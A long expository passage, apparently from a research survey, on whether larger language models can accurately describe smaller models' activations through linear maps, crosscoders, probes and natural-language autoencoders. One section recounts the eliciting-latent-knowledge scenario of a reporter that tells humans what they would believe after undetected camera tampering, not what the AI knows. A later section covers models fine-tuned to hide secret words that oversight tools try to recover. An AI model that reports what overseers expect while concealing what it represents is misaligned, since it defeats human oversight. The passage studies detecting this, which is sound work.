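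Zhang and Xin limit their claim to one pair of models, one task, one depth and one kind of map. They also point out that the 410M model originally got fewer than 10% of the questions right, and that a stronger reader or an easier task might give a different result. There are two further reasons for caution. The 410M model had already processed the full text and question, so a weaker model's activations could add little. And because the comparison doesn't include Pythia 160M answering alone, some of the drop after replacement may come from the smaller model's weaker reasoning.

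Mapped activations that are too inaccurate to help with reasoning could still be good enough to support a description. In this experiment, they replaced the reader's own activations throughout the prompt, and every later step had to build on them. For a description, a single vector has to convey what it stands for, while the rest of the prompt stays intact. Vicuna 13B, for example, described people from Vicuna 7B's activations.

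Zhang and Xin suggest training future maps for how well the receiving model can use the mapped activations. That makes sense for getting two models to work together. But it is a problem for finding out what the target model represents, because the map may learn to produce whatever the receiving model responds well to, as described in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*.

### One shared space for many models

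Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used mapped activations for descriptions. They connected models from several families through a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has an encoder into the space and a decoder out of it, so an activation passes from one model to another through the first model's encoder and the second's decoder. The encoders and decoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and to place different models' activations for the same text close together.

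Kim and colleagues first checked which models were suitable by fitting simple linear maps between Llama 3.2 3B and nine candidates. For four of them, the maps picked the right text out of 4,096 at least 98.6% of the time. For the other five, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the maps succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, so they left those models out. Their later results therefore apply to models they chose for mapping well. Even for the four good candidates, the linear maps explained only about 35% to 44% of the variance, so a map can pick the right text almost every time while missing more than half of the variance.

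The next test encoded a model's activations into the shared space and decoded them back into the same model. The four models used to build the space, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, kept 98% to 99% of the variance in their activations. OLMo 2 7B, which joined later, kept 73%, and Qwen3 14B kept 59%. Activations in those two models have more dimensions than the shared space, which probably explains part of the loss. (This problem doesn't arise between a small target and a large reader unless the space connecting them has fewer dimensions than the target's activations.) The missing variance did little harm to OLMo's predictions, however. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by only 0.043, compared with 4.5 for replacing it with zeros. The share of variance a map loses, whether high or low, is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

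Kim and colleagues also took SmolLM2 1.7B's activation for the last token of a text, mapped it into OLMo 2 7B, and had OLMo's upper layers predict the next token. The prediction matched OLMo's usual one 78% of the time, so OLMo could work with the mapped activation. But the prediction matched SmolLM2's only 64% of the time, which is how often the two models normally agree. Other pairs gave similar results. When Qwen3 4B continued from a Llama activation in a sentence about which AI model it was, the output was "I am Qwen".

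This is a reason for caution when using the reader to learn about the target, because the mapped activation conveyed roughly what the text was and the reader then made its own prediction. The test exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the reader kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens and could rely on them. When the reader describes a patched activation, it has not processed the original text, though it can still rely on its own knowledge.

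Kim and colleagues gave an existing NLA for Qwen2.5 7B activations mapped from other models. They trained a text classifier to tell from the NLA's descriptions which of nine kinds of text the source model had processed, such as math problems or toxic comments. The classifier was right for 95% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5 7B's own activations. For the four smaller models it was right for 88% to 94%, with SmolLM2 1.7B, the smallest, doing best.

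A larger reader can recognize the general kind of text from a smaller model's mapped activations, but the details are less reliable. Qwen2.5 7B, Llama and SmolLM2 all processed the same medical text. The NLA described Qwen's own activation as a magazine piece about cancer and the results of a prevention trial. For Llama's activation, it gave the subject as aging and cancer, and for SmolLM2's, prostate cancer imaging and therapy. The models may have represented the text differently, or the map may have kept only "medical article about cancer" and the NLA may have made up the rest.

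### Mapping there and back

R² can't show whether the target's features survive, but an experimenter can check this by mapping the activations into the reader's space and back again. The first map, f, predicts the reader's activations from the target's. A second map, g, predicts the target's activations from the reader's. The experimenter takes new texts, computes g(f(h)), and measures each feature before and after. If sᵢ is the original strength of feature i and ŝᵢ its strength after the round trip, then

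recoveryᵢ = 1 − E(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)² / Var(sᵢ)

The features can be directions from an SAE or from probes trained on the target. In the worked example, recovery is 1 for a and 0 for b. The experimenter has to measure recovery for each feature separately, because the round trip preserves 99% of the target's variance even though it loses b.

This works for least-squares maps because, if the target's features are independent, each one comes back multiplied by the R² of predicting it from the reader's activations, possibly mixed with traces of others. The round trip therefore measures how well the reader predicts the target rather than how well the target predicts the reader.

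The correlation between sᵢ and ŝᵢ is a poor substitute for this formula because it ignores size. If b and c have a chance correlation of 0.01, b is recovered at about one ten-thousandth of its original strength. The correlation between sᵢ and ŝᵢ could still be close to 1, even though the recovery is practically 0.

The return map must also learn only from the reader's own activations. If the experimenter fits it on mapped activations, or trains the two maps to undo each other, it can learn to decode information that the reader would never use. Chen and colleagues did train their maps partly to undo each other. Gemma 2 2B's prediction loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53 when its activations were mapped into Gemma 2 9B's space and back. But when the 9B model continued from the mapped activations, its loss was 3.28, which is worse than either model on its own (the 9B model normally has a loss of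 2.36). The mapped activations kept almost all the information the smaller model uses, but in a form the larger model couldn't use properly. Pythia 70M and 160M showed the same pattern, while GPT-2 medium did about as well from mapped activations as GPT-2 small did by itself.

### Using a probe from the reader

A probe can test more directly whether the map puts a feature where the reader represents it. The experimenter trains the probe on the reader's own activations, at the layer where patching will happen, then applies it unchanged to mapped activations from the target. If a sentiment probe can classify mapped activations from new reviews, the map has put sentiment in roughly the right place. The probe's accuracy on the reader's own activations for the same reviews gives a ceiling, and its accuracy on mapped activations with shuffled labels gives a chance baseline.

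Retraining the probe on mapped activations would hide what the reader loses. In the worked example, b may arrive at a hundredth of its strength in an arbitrary direction. A new probe can find that direction, multiply by 100, and read b perfectly, although the reader would treat it as noise. Chen and colleagues compared retrained and reused probes after mapping activations from Pythia 160M down to Pythia 70M. On selected SAE features, retrained probes almost matched probes made for the 160M model, while reused probes were less accurate but still better than chance on most datasets. Probes that used the whole activation did about as well without retraining.

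Even within a single model, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to judge claims in Arabic, its answers scored 0.523, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on its activations for the same task scored 0.871.

Passing the test with the reader's own probe doesn't guarantee a correct description either, but it narrows down where the information was lost. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a probe in the shared space detected sentiment in OLMo 2 7B's activations almost perfectly, with a score of 0.968. Yet the classifier recognized only 6% of the sentiment texts from the NLA's descriptions, compared with at least 86% for each of the other eight kinds. Kim and colleagues conclude that the information was lost either on the way from the shared space to Qwen2.5 7B or when the NLA put the activation into words. A sentiment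 probe trained on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations could show which. If it fails on OLMo's mapped activations, the decoder has probably lost the sentiment or put it in the wrong place. If it succeeds, the sentiment reached the NLA, which then left it out of the description.

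## Small-model concepts that the larger model lacks

A sentiment probe can check a map only if the larger model represents sentiment, which it almost certainly does. But a small model may have other features that the larger model never developed, sometimes because the larger model solves the same problem in a better way. The larger model has to describe these features in terms of its own.

### Four kinds of mismatch

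Suppose that both models have learned to predict film reviews, and that the smaller one is the target.

The small model may have a feature that the larger model lacks. For example, it might have one for reviews written entirely in lower case, because those tend to be short, while the larger model predicts length from other clues and doesn't represent lower case. A least-squares map from the small model's activations to the larger model's then shrinks the feature to almost nothing, and the larger model describes whatever else is in the activation.

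The larger model may also split one of the small model's features into several. Suppose the small model has a single feature for negative reviews, and the larger model has separate ones for boredom, disappointment and anger. If the three are equally common and every negative review shows exactly one of them, the map converts the small model's feature into a mixture of one third of each. None of the texts used to fit the map would produce this mixture in the larger model. If the larger model then outputs "bored and angry", it has added a distinction that the small model doesn't make.

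Sometimes features in the two models activate on the same inputs but have different effects. Both models might have a feature for sarcasm, which the small model uses to predict exclamation marks and the larger model uses to infer that the writer means the opposite of what they say. The label "sarcasm" then correctly describes when the small model's feature activates, but it would be wrong to conclude that the small model interprets sarcastic praise as criticism.

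Finally, the small model may use a crude shortcut in place of a concept that the larger model represents correctly. For example, the small model might flag reviews that contain the word "not", and the larger model might read this as negative sentiment. This is probably the hardest mismatch to notice, because the incorrect description matches the small model's behavior most of the time.

### Ontology identification

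Alignment researchers studied the general problem before these experiments. They call it ontology identification, the task of finding where the concepts of one model of the world appear in another. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats it as a crucial part of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The paper gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI may have no variable for this, only one for each point in space that records what is there. To answer "Where is the diamond?", a trained reporter has to compute the diamond's location, a single human concept, from many of the AI's variables.

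Christiano and colleagues point out that training could produce a reporter that translates the AI's variables into human concepts, or one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on training examples that people can judge correctly. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the camera too cleverly for people to notice.

In that scenario, the system under study is more capable than the people who question it. When a larger model reads a smaller one, the reader is more capable, but the evidence has the same weakness, because a wrong translation can agree with the right one on every ordinary case.

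### A label that fits 850 of 1,000 reviews

Take the small model that flags reviews containing "not", and suppose the reader calls this feature "negative sentiment". With invented numbers, 1,000 reviews might divide up like this:

| | Contains "not" | Doesn't contain "not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative review | 400 | 100 |
| Positive review | 50 | 450 |

The label "negative sentiment" fits the feature on 850 reviews, made up of 400 negative ones with "not" and 450 positive ones without it. The correlation between the feature and the label is 0.70, far above the average of about 0.15 for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. But "contains 'not'" and "negative sentiment" make identical predictions on those 850 reviews, so only the other 150 can show which description is right, and the label is wrong about all of them. For example, the feature activates on "The film was not bad at all",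 which is positive, and does not activate on "A dull, lifeless mess", which is negative.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this. If the reader gets five reviews that activate the feature, the chance that all five are negative is (400/450)⁵, or about 55%. If someone then checks the label on ten random reviews, the chance that it fits all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

The same numbers show how a map can cause the mistake even when the reader has its own feature for the word "not". Suppose the small model has no other feature related to sentiment. Least squares sends its "not" feature to the reader's "not" direction at full strength, but also to the reader's direction for negative sentiment, at a strength of

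400/450 − 100/550 ≈ 0.71

This is the share of negative reviews among those with "not" minus the share among those without it. The map includes the extra term because "not" helps predict the reader's sentiment feature on the fitting texts. Fitting the map on texts where "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews would remove the term, but an experimenter would first have to suspect the confusion.

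A good description of the feature would include both what activates it, the word "not", and how the small model uses it, as evidence of a bad rating. "Negative sentiment" is a fair description of the use alone. If the small model uses the feature to predict a bad rating, then the feature is its concept of a negative review, though a poor one. But the label still leads to false predictions for 150 reviews, including that the small model will treat "not bad at all" as praise.

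Each pair of rival descriptions disagrees on its own set of inputs, so the 150 reviews still can't distinguish "contains 'not'" from "contains a negation" unless some of them contain words like "never".

### Matching single neurons

How often two models lack each other's features depends on what counts as a match. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium models that should be about as similar as possible. The models had the same design and training data and differed only in the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through all five and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most with its own.

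With so many candidates, the best correlation will be above zero even by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, a little over 1%, had an excess correlation above 0.5 when averaged over the four other models. The share was similar for Pythia 160M and about 4% for GPT-2 small. Since a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, changing its size should leave even fewer matches.

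The other 96% to 99% of neurons may still stand for concepts that the other models have, since a model can spread a concept over many neurons. The neurons that matched usually had a clear meaning; one, for example, activates in medical texts. For the rest, the result mostly suggests that single neurons are the wrong unit to compare.

### Moving SAE features into a larger model

Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from small models to larger ones in the same family. They mapped each of the larger model's activations into the small model's space, applied the small model's SAE, and mapped the result back. An SAE transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left as much as 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. This mainly reflects what only the larger model represents, because a dictionary of small-model features can't describe it. The result is therefore little evidence about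 concepts that the larger model lacks.

Chen and colleagues used a Pythia 70M SAE as the starting point for training one on Pythia 160M. Training needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than it did from a random start, and the features moved less. Many of the small model's features were apparently already close to directions that are useful for describing the larger model.

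An experiment with GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium tested which features transfer. Another language model rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list activates on both sentences, so it counts as structural, while a feature for food activates only on the first and counts as semantic.

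They then measured how much each feature contributes to predicting the next token in each model. The contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight its direction gives to the token that actually follows. The transfer score is the correlation between the contributions in the two models. It roughly covers both parts of what makes a counterpart, because it is high only if the feature activates in the same places and pushes the prediction the same way in both models.

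Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings, while the machinery for grammar and structure stays similar. If so, splitting should be common among features about content, which are usually the ones people want described. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models in one family, and the map may account for some of the low scores. The sorting of features into structural and semantic is also rough, since it relies on another model's rewrites.

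A feature's use can change after transfer to a larger model. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still did this for one head, but it also switched attention on, and they had no explanation for that.

### What an R² of 0.844 leaves open

Yenugula (2026), in *Wiring Beats Blending*, measured how well a larger model's activations predict a smaller model's. This is the useful direction for finding concepts the larger model lacks, and the round trip tests it too. The models were Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 410M, which have the same training data and the same number of layers. For each layer, Yenugula fitted a linear map from the larger model to the smaller one on 8,000 texts and tested it on 2,000 others. On average, the map predicted 0.844 of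 the variance in the smaller model's pooled activations, which summarize a whole text in one vector, for example by averaging over its tokens. A rotation with a single scale factor predicted 0.717, so a large part of the difference between the models is a difference in axes.

It is tempting to read the remaining 0.156 as the share of the small model's concepts that the larger one lacks. There are several other explanations for it:

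- The relationship between the models may not be linear.
- A map with 2,048 inputs and 8,000 fitting texts has some estimation error. The method used, ridge regression, also shrinks the map's coefficients on purpose to keep this error down.
- The map connects layers with the same number, which may not be the ones that match best. The fit was worst at layers 3 to 5.
- Some of the variance may be peculiar to one training run and not represent anything that deserves to be called a concept.

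The figure could also understate the problem, because a missing concept may account for very little variance. If pooling averages over 128 tokens, a feature that activates on only one of them keeps 1/128 of its strength. Fitting the same kind of map between two 410M models with different seeds would provide a baseline, because any gap that remains between them can't be due to size.

### Crosscoders

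A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a way of finding shared features without having to match two dictionaries afterwards. For models A and B, it approximates the activations on the same text as

h_A ≈ Σ fⱼ aⱼ + constant

h_B ≈ Σ fⱼ bⱼ + constant

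Feature j has the same strength fⱼ in both models but a separate direction in each, aⱼ in model A and bⱼ in model B. If the length of bⱼ is close to 0, the feature counts as exclusive to A.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from, which are the same size. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, although they didn't investigate further. (Comparing directions like this makes sense only because one model started as a copy of the other.)

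They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked at which layers share features. The early layers of all three models grouped together, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger models. This result is preliminary, and they had not yet looked at the features behind it, but it suggests that a small model's middle-layer features are the most likely to lack counterparts in larger models.

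Crosscoders can count a feature as exclusive when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the training penalty, which for each feature is

fⱼ (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖)

If a concept has strength f and a direction of length 1 in each model, the penalty is 2f whether the concept is stored as one shared feature or as two exclusive features, which add f each. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version during training. It can also shrink a model's direction for a concept to zero when the concept is present in that model but weaker than in the other.

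To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly exclusive feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. If the multiple is close to 0 for the model that supposedly lacks the feature, the feature is exclusive. If the two multiples are about equal, both models have it. The researchers applied a version of this check to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had assigned to the chat model alone failed it.

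A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize length, removed most of the errors. The features it found also affected behavior. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features ranked most specific to the chat model and added the more specific half to the base model's activations. This closed about 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6%. The method still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

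Besides listing shared features as exclusive, a crosscoder may miss features that really are exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examines ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow quirk. Of two crosscoders trained with the improved rule, one found a feature responsible for the quirk in only five of the models and the other in only four. The paper's own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models, found one in all ten.

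Crosscoders also work on models with different architectures, which a small target and a large reader will often have. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares a Qwen model with a Llama model and reports a feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives found only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism found only in Llama. Such features may come more from training data than from architecture or size. Features exclusive to one model are also generally hard to describe. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that they tend to activate often and on several unrelated things.

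### The same model can give different features

Differences between two models' SAE features may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Only 42% of the features in one SAE had a match in the other, where a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that represents it. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

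Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who found that feature in a small model's SAE but not in a larger model's could easily and wrongly conclude that the larger model lacks the concept.

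Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, although they used smaller SAEs than Paulo and Belrose and compared only the directions that represent features. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones activated less often, mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments, and deleting them did little damage. Yet together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided that region up differently.

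A feature can be missing from the larger model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) even though the larger model represents everything in that feature. An experimenter can control for this by first measuring how many features match between two SAEs of the small model. If only 42% match, a 40% match between the small model and the large one is no evidence of missing concepts. Both comparisons have to use the same matching rule, which should rely on activations over the same texts because directions in different models aren't comparable. The SAEs should also be the same size, since a larger SAE often splits a feature into more specific ones even when the model is the same.

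### Testing for a missing counterpart

It is safer to leave the larger model's SAE out of the test altogether and use its full activations. The experimenter starts with a feature of the small model that recurs across several SAE seeds, then proceeds as follows:

1. **Predict the feature.** Run both models on the same texts and fit a linear prediction of the feature's strength from the larger model's activations. Repeat this for several of the larger model's layers, and measure R² on new texts.
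2. **Compare it with control features.** Do the same for other features of the small model that activate about as often and as strongly, are equally stable across seeds, and are of the same kind, structural or semantic. If they are much easier to predict at every layer, the larger model may lack the feature. If they are just as hard, the problem is probably the fit.
3. **Score the description where the concepts disagree.** Train a probe on the larger model for the reader's label, such as "negative sentiment". In a large collection of texts, find those where the feature is active and the probe isn't, and those where the probe is active and the feature isn't. Test the label on equal numbers of both.

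The controls matter most for rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features activate on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or about 180 times in 100,000 tokens. That gives very few examples for fitting a predictor with thousands of inputs, so R² could well be low even if the larger model had an exact counterpart.

A high R² doesn't guarantee a correct description. The larger model's activations almost certainly encode whether a review contains "not", so the shortcut would pass the first two steps. Only the disagreement set, the reviews where the feature and the probe differ, exposes it. The experimenter doesn't have to think of "not" beforehand, because the word should be easy to spot in those reviews.

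This set also includes the probe's mistakes. If the probe is wrong about 5% of the 1,000 reviews, at the same rate for those with and without "not", the apparent disagreement set grows from 150 to about 185 reviews, and roughly 23% of those are probe errors. Someone therefore has to check the sentiment of the selected reviews independently before scoring the label.

None of this reveals what the models use a feature for. To find out, the experimenter can suppress the feature in the small model, suppress the direction that predicts it in the larger one, and compare how the outputs change. The four kinds of mismatch should then give different results:

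| Mismatch | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| No such feature | R² is well below that of the controls at every layer |
| Several features in place of one | The larger model's features predict it well together, but poorly one at a time |
| Same inputs, different use | R² is high, but suppression changes the two models' outputs in different ways |
| Crude shortcut | The label does well on ordinary texts and fails on the disagreement set |

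## Models trained on different data

Two models can share a concept and still have learned different facts about it. Both may represent Norway, for example, but only the target has read that Alice comes from there. When a reader describes the target's activation at "Alice", three things can go wrong:

- The reader has never come across Alice. Unless it can get the country from the activation, it has to guess.
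- The reader has learned that Alice comes from Sweden, or would guess so from her surname. What it expects now conflicts with what the target has learned.
- The experimenters fitted the map, or trained the reader, on other kinds of text or on the target as it was before it learned about Alice.

A small target and a large reader usually differ in all these ways as well as in size. Researchers can avoid the difference in size by training one copy of a model on new facts and having another copy read the first copy's representations.

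### Seventy-two invented people

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, did this with a dataset called PersonaQA. (This is the paper behind the Alice example, which has appeared under two titles.) They invented 72 people and gave each a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two language models then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in total. The dataset has three versions:

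| Version | Person | Country | Sport | Board game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | Scrabble |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | Ticket to Ride |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Lexical Read |

A reader model can guess many of the plausible facts from the name. In the shuffled version the name is misleading, but the reader model has still learned all the possible answers, whereas in the fantasy version the answers are new to it too.

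Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate target on each version. The targets and readers all came from Llama 3.1 8B, so any difference in the information they encoded came from fine-tuning, not size. The target processed only the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader then completed phrases such as "The favorite food of x". A completion counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

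The experiment tested two kinds of reader. The first used Patchscopes without training. The last token's activation was patched into each of the reader's layers in turn, and the reader was scored as correct if any of the resulting outputs was right. The second was trained with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of the activation oracle, and received the activations of all the tokens at one layer. The scores are averages over the target's layers 1 to 15.

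On the plausible version, the LIT reader named the right country for 72% of the people and the right board game for 42%. Patchscopes got 17% of the countries and 42% of the board games. These scores are weak evidence about the target, because the original model named 36% of the countries from the text alone.

With the shuffled version, the readers mostly failed to report what the target had learned. Li and colleagues also scored the same kind of readings against the plausible facts, which this target had never been taught:

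| | LIT, taught facts | LIT, plausible facts | Patchscopes, taught facts | Patchscopes, plausible facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 3% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Music genre | 6% | 49% | 10% | 39% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% | 24% | 41% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% | 27% | 47% |

For countries, the LIT reader gave the plausible answer 94% of the time, compared with 72% on the target that had learned those countries, so the answer evidently didn't depend on what the target had been taught. The result was similar for a second model, Ministral 8B, whose LIT reader named every country correctly on the plausible version and 1% of them on the shuffled one.

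Patchscopes scored higher on sports (24%) and board games (27%), but probably because it had many attempts at a question with few likely answers. When Li and colleagues sampled the original model equally often without giving it any activations, it scored 19% on both.

The paper concludes that the readers mostly reported their own knowledge. That is likely, but this experiment can't establish it, because the target started from the same model. Before fine-tuning, the target also associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, and its activation may still contain that association after it has learned "France". A reader that answers "Pakistan" has missed the new fact, but it could be reporting something that is in the activation rather than its own knowledge.

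Both readers scored 0% on all six fantasy attributes. The target had learned these facts reasonably well. When prompted directly with phrases such as "x is from", it got between 50% (board games) and 92% (music genres) right, while the original model got none right. But the fantasy version is a harsh test, because the reader has to produce words it has never seen, such as "Zephyrball". The shuffled version is fairer in this respect.

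### What a probe found in the same activations

The zeros could also mean that the activation at a person's name doesn't contain the facts. A model might retrieve someone's favorite sport only when the text requires it.

To check this, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and fine-tuned a target model on all of them. They then trained a probe for each attribute on 160 of the people. Each probe received a single activation, from the last token of "My name is x" at layer 15. On the other 40 people, the probes were right 25% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. That is about 60 correct predictions out of 240, when guessing would give about 24, and the difference is too large to explain by chance.

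The activation therefore contains some information about the facts. The target must also represent this information in a similar way for different people, or the probes wouldn't have worked on people they weren't trained on. Training the same probes on the model before fine-tuning would help check whether the invented names themselves contain hints. The 25% is probably an underestimate, since 160 examples are very few for a probe with 4,096 inputs.

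But the probe doesn't show that the target uses this information, or that a reader should have been able to find it. The probe only had to choose among ten answers, and it had learned from labeled examples which direction stands for Zephyrball in this particular target. The reader had no such examples. If fine-tuning gives a direction a new meaning, a reader trained before that could not have learned the new meaning.

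To test whether teaching the reader the same facts would help, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one on the biographies of some of the 200 people and then gave it the usual LIT training. Before the LIT training, it recalled 97% of the sports and 93% of the foods it had been taught, but only 14% of the countries. In an earlier version of the paper, the fully trained reader scored 0% on people it hadn't read about. In the 2026 ICML version, it scored above zero, but it did about as well when the target had never learned the facts.

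The reader improved because it had learned the word "Zephyrball", not because it got more information from the target. Guessing among the ten possible sports gives the right answer about a tenth of the time, and the reader's training had never required it to find a person's favorite sport in another model's activations. A larger reader with broader knowledge can likewise score better without reading the target any better.

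### An oracle that recovered some of the facts

Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles can recover biographical facts that a target learned in fine-tuning. The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people. Ahmed Hassan, for instance, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. Each oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, and it then read a fine-tuned copy of that model that had processed "My name is Ahmed Hassan". The two studies differ in several ways:

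| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Reader's training | Questions about an assistant's instructions | The same, plus yes/no questions about texts and predicting nearby text |
| Target's training | Biographies and interviews as plain text | The same kinds of text as replies to a message containing only the name |
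| Target layers read | 1 to 15, with scores averaged | Halfway through the model (a middle layer for Claude) |

On questions about 600 facts, the open models' oracles answered about 14% correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models scored higher as the training became more varied, but Claude scored about the same with every training mixture.

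Some of the rise from 5% to 14% might come from better guessing. Popular sports remain just as common after shuffling, and training may have taught the oracle to give short, likely answers. Having the same oracle read the original model's activations for the same names would be a good control. The 35% is harder to explain by guessing, because often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so repeating the same answer for everyone would usually be wrong.

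The way the targets learned the facts may also have helped. Karvonen and colleagues trained them to write a whole biography from only a name, which could encourage a model to retrieve the facts as soon as it reaches the name. Plain biographies encourage this less. Neither study tested this explanation.

The fine-tuned target models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, such as what someone's favorite sport is, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, which would limit what any model could read from them. Yet the Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes/no questions than their targets did, so the activations seem to hold some information that the targets couldn't use to answer those questions.

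The two studies are compatible. A well-trained reader can sometimes report a fact that only the target has learned, at least when the reader has already learned the words for the answer. But the open models' oracles were wrong about 86% of the time on facts that their targets could mostly state when asked. Karvonen and colleagues also note that oracles tend to give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

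### When the target changes after the reader's training

Training an NLA takes a lot of computation, so it matters whether an NLA trained on the original model still works on fine-tuned copies of it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tested this with NLAs for four models, using 20 fine-tuned copies of each model. Each copy was trained to hint at its own secret word.

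The share of an activation's variance that an NLA can rebuild from its own description shows how much information the description contains. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared this share between the original model and its fine-tuned copies, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. A shift of 1 is about the typical distance between a neutral prompt's activation and the average across neutral prompts.

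| Model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in variance explained, secret-word prompts | Change, neutral prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

(The shifts are medians over the 20 copies, and the changes are averages.)

For the three smaller models, the NLA worked about as well on the fine-tuned copies as on the original, or slightly better. It did clearly worse on the copies of Llama, the largest model. Fine-tuning had shifted Llama's activations the most, and its NLA's performance also fell more for a shift of a given size. Size may not be the reason, because Llama is the only model with 70 billion parameters and comes from a different family. Its NLA had the highest performance before fine-tuning, so even its worst results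 were comparable to those for the original Qwen model.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the change from fine-tuning the descriptions captured. If an NLA missed all of that change and always rebuilt the original model's activation, the variance explained should fall by about as much as the shift, which is 0.72 for Llama. It fell by 0.31, so the descriptions seem to have captured more than half of the change. Much of what they captured could be general, though, such as the fact that the model is playing a guessing game, and a single secret word may account for very little variance.

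The amount of retraining makes a big difference. The NLA for Qwen2.5 7B still worked on a copy that had been lightly fine-tuned to sound more human. But it was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base and was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Two models of the same family and size can therefore differ too much for one reader to work on both, and a small target that shares only its family with a large reader may differ from it even more.

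To test whether the NLAs could name the secret words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's activation for the same prompt and had the NLA describe the difference. The subtraction removes much of what the two models share. In PersonaQA, it should remove most of the old association between Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan, if fine-tuning left that association unchanged.

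For most of the copies, the descriptions included the secret word at some token position, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. The NLAs often mentioned "book", and less often "song", whichever copy they were reading, so their apparent success on the copies with those secrets was misleading.

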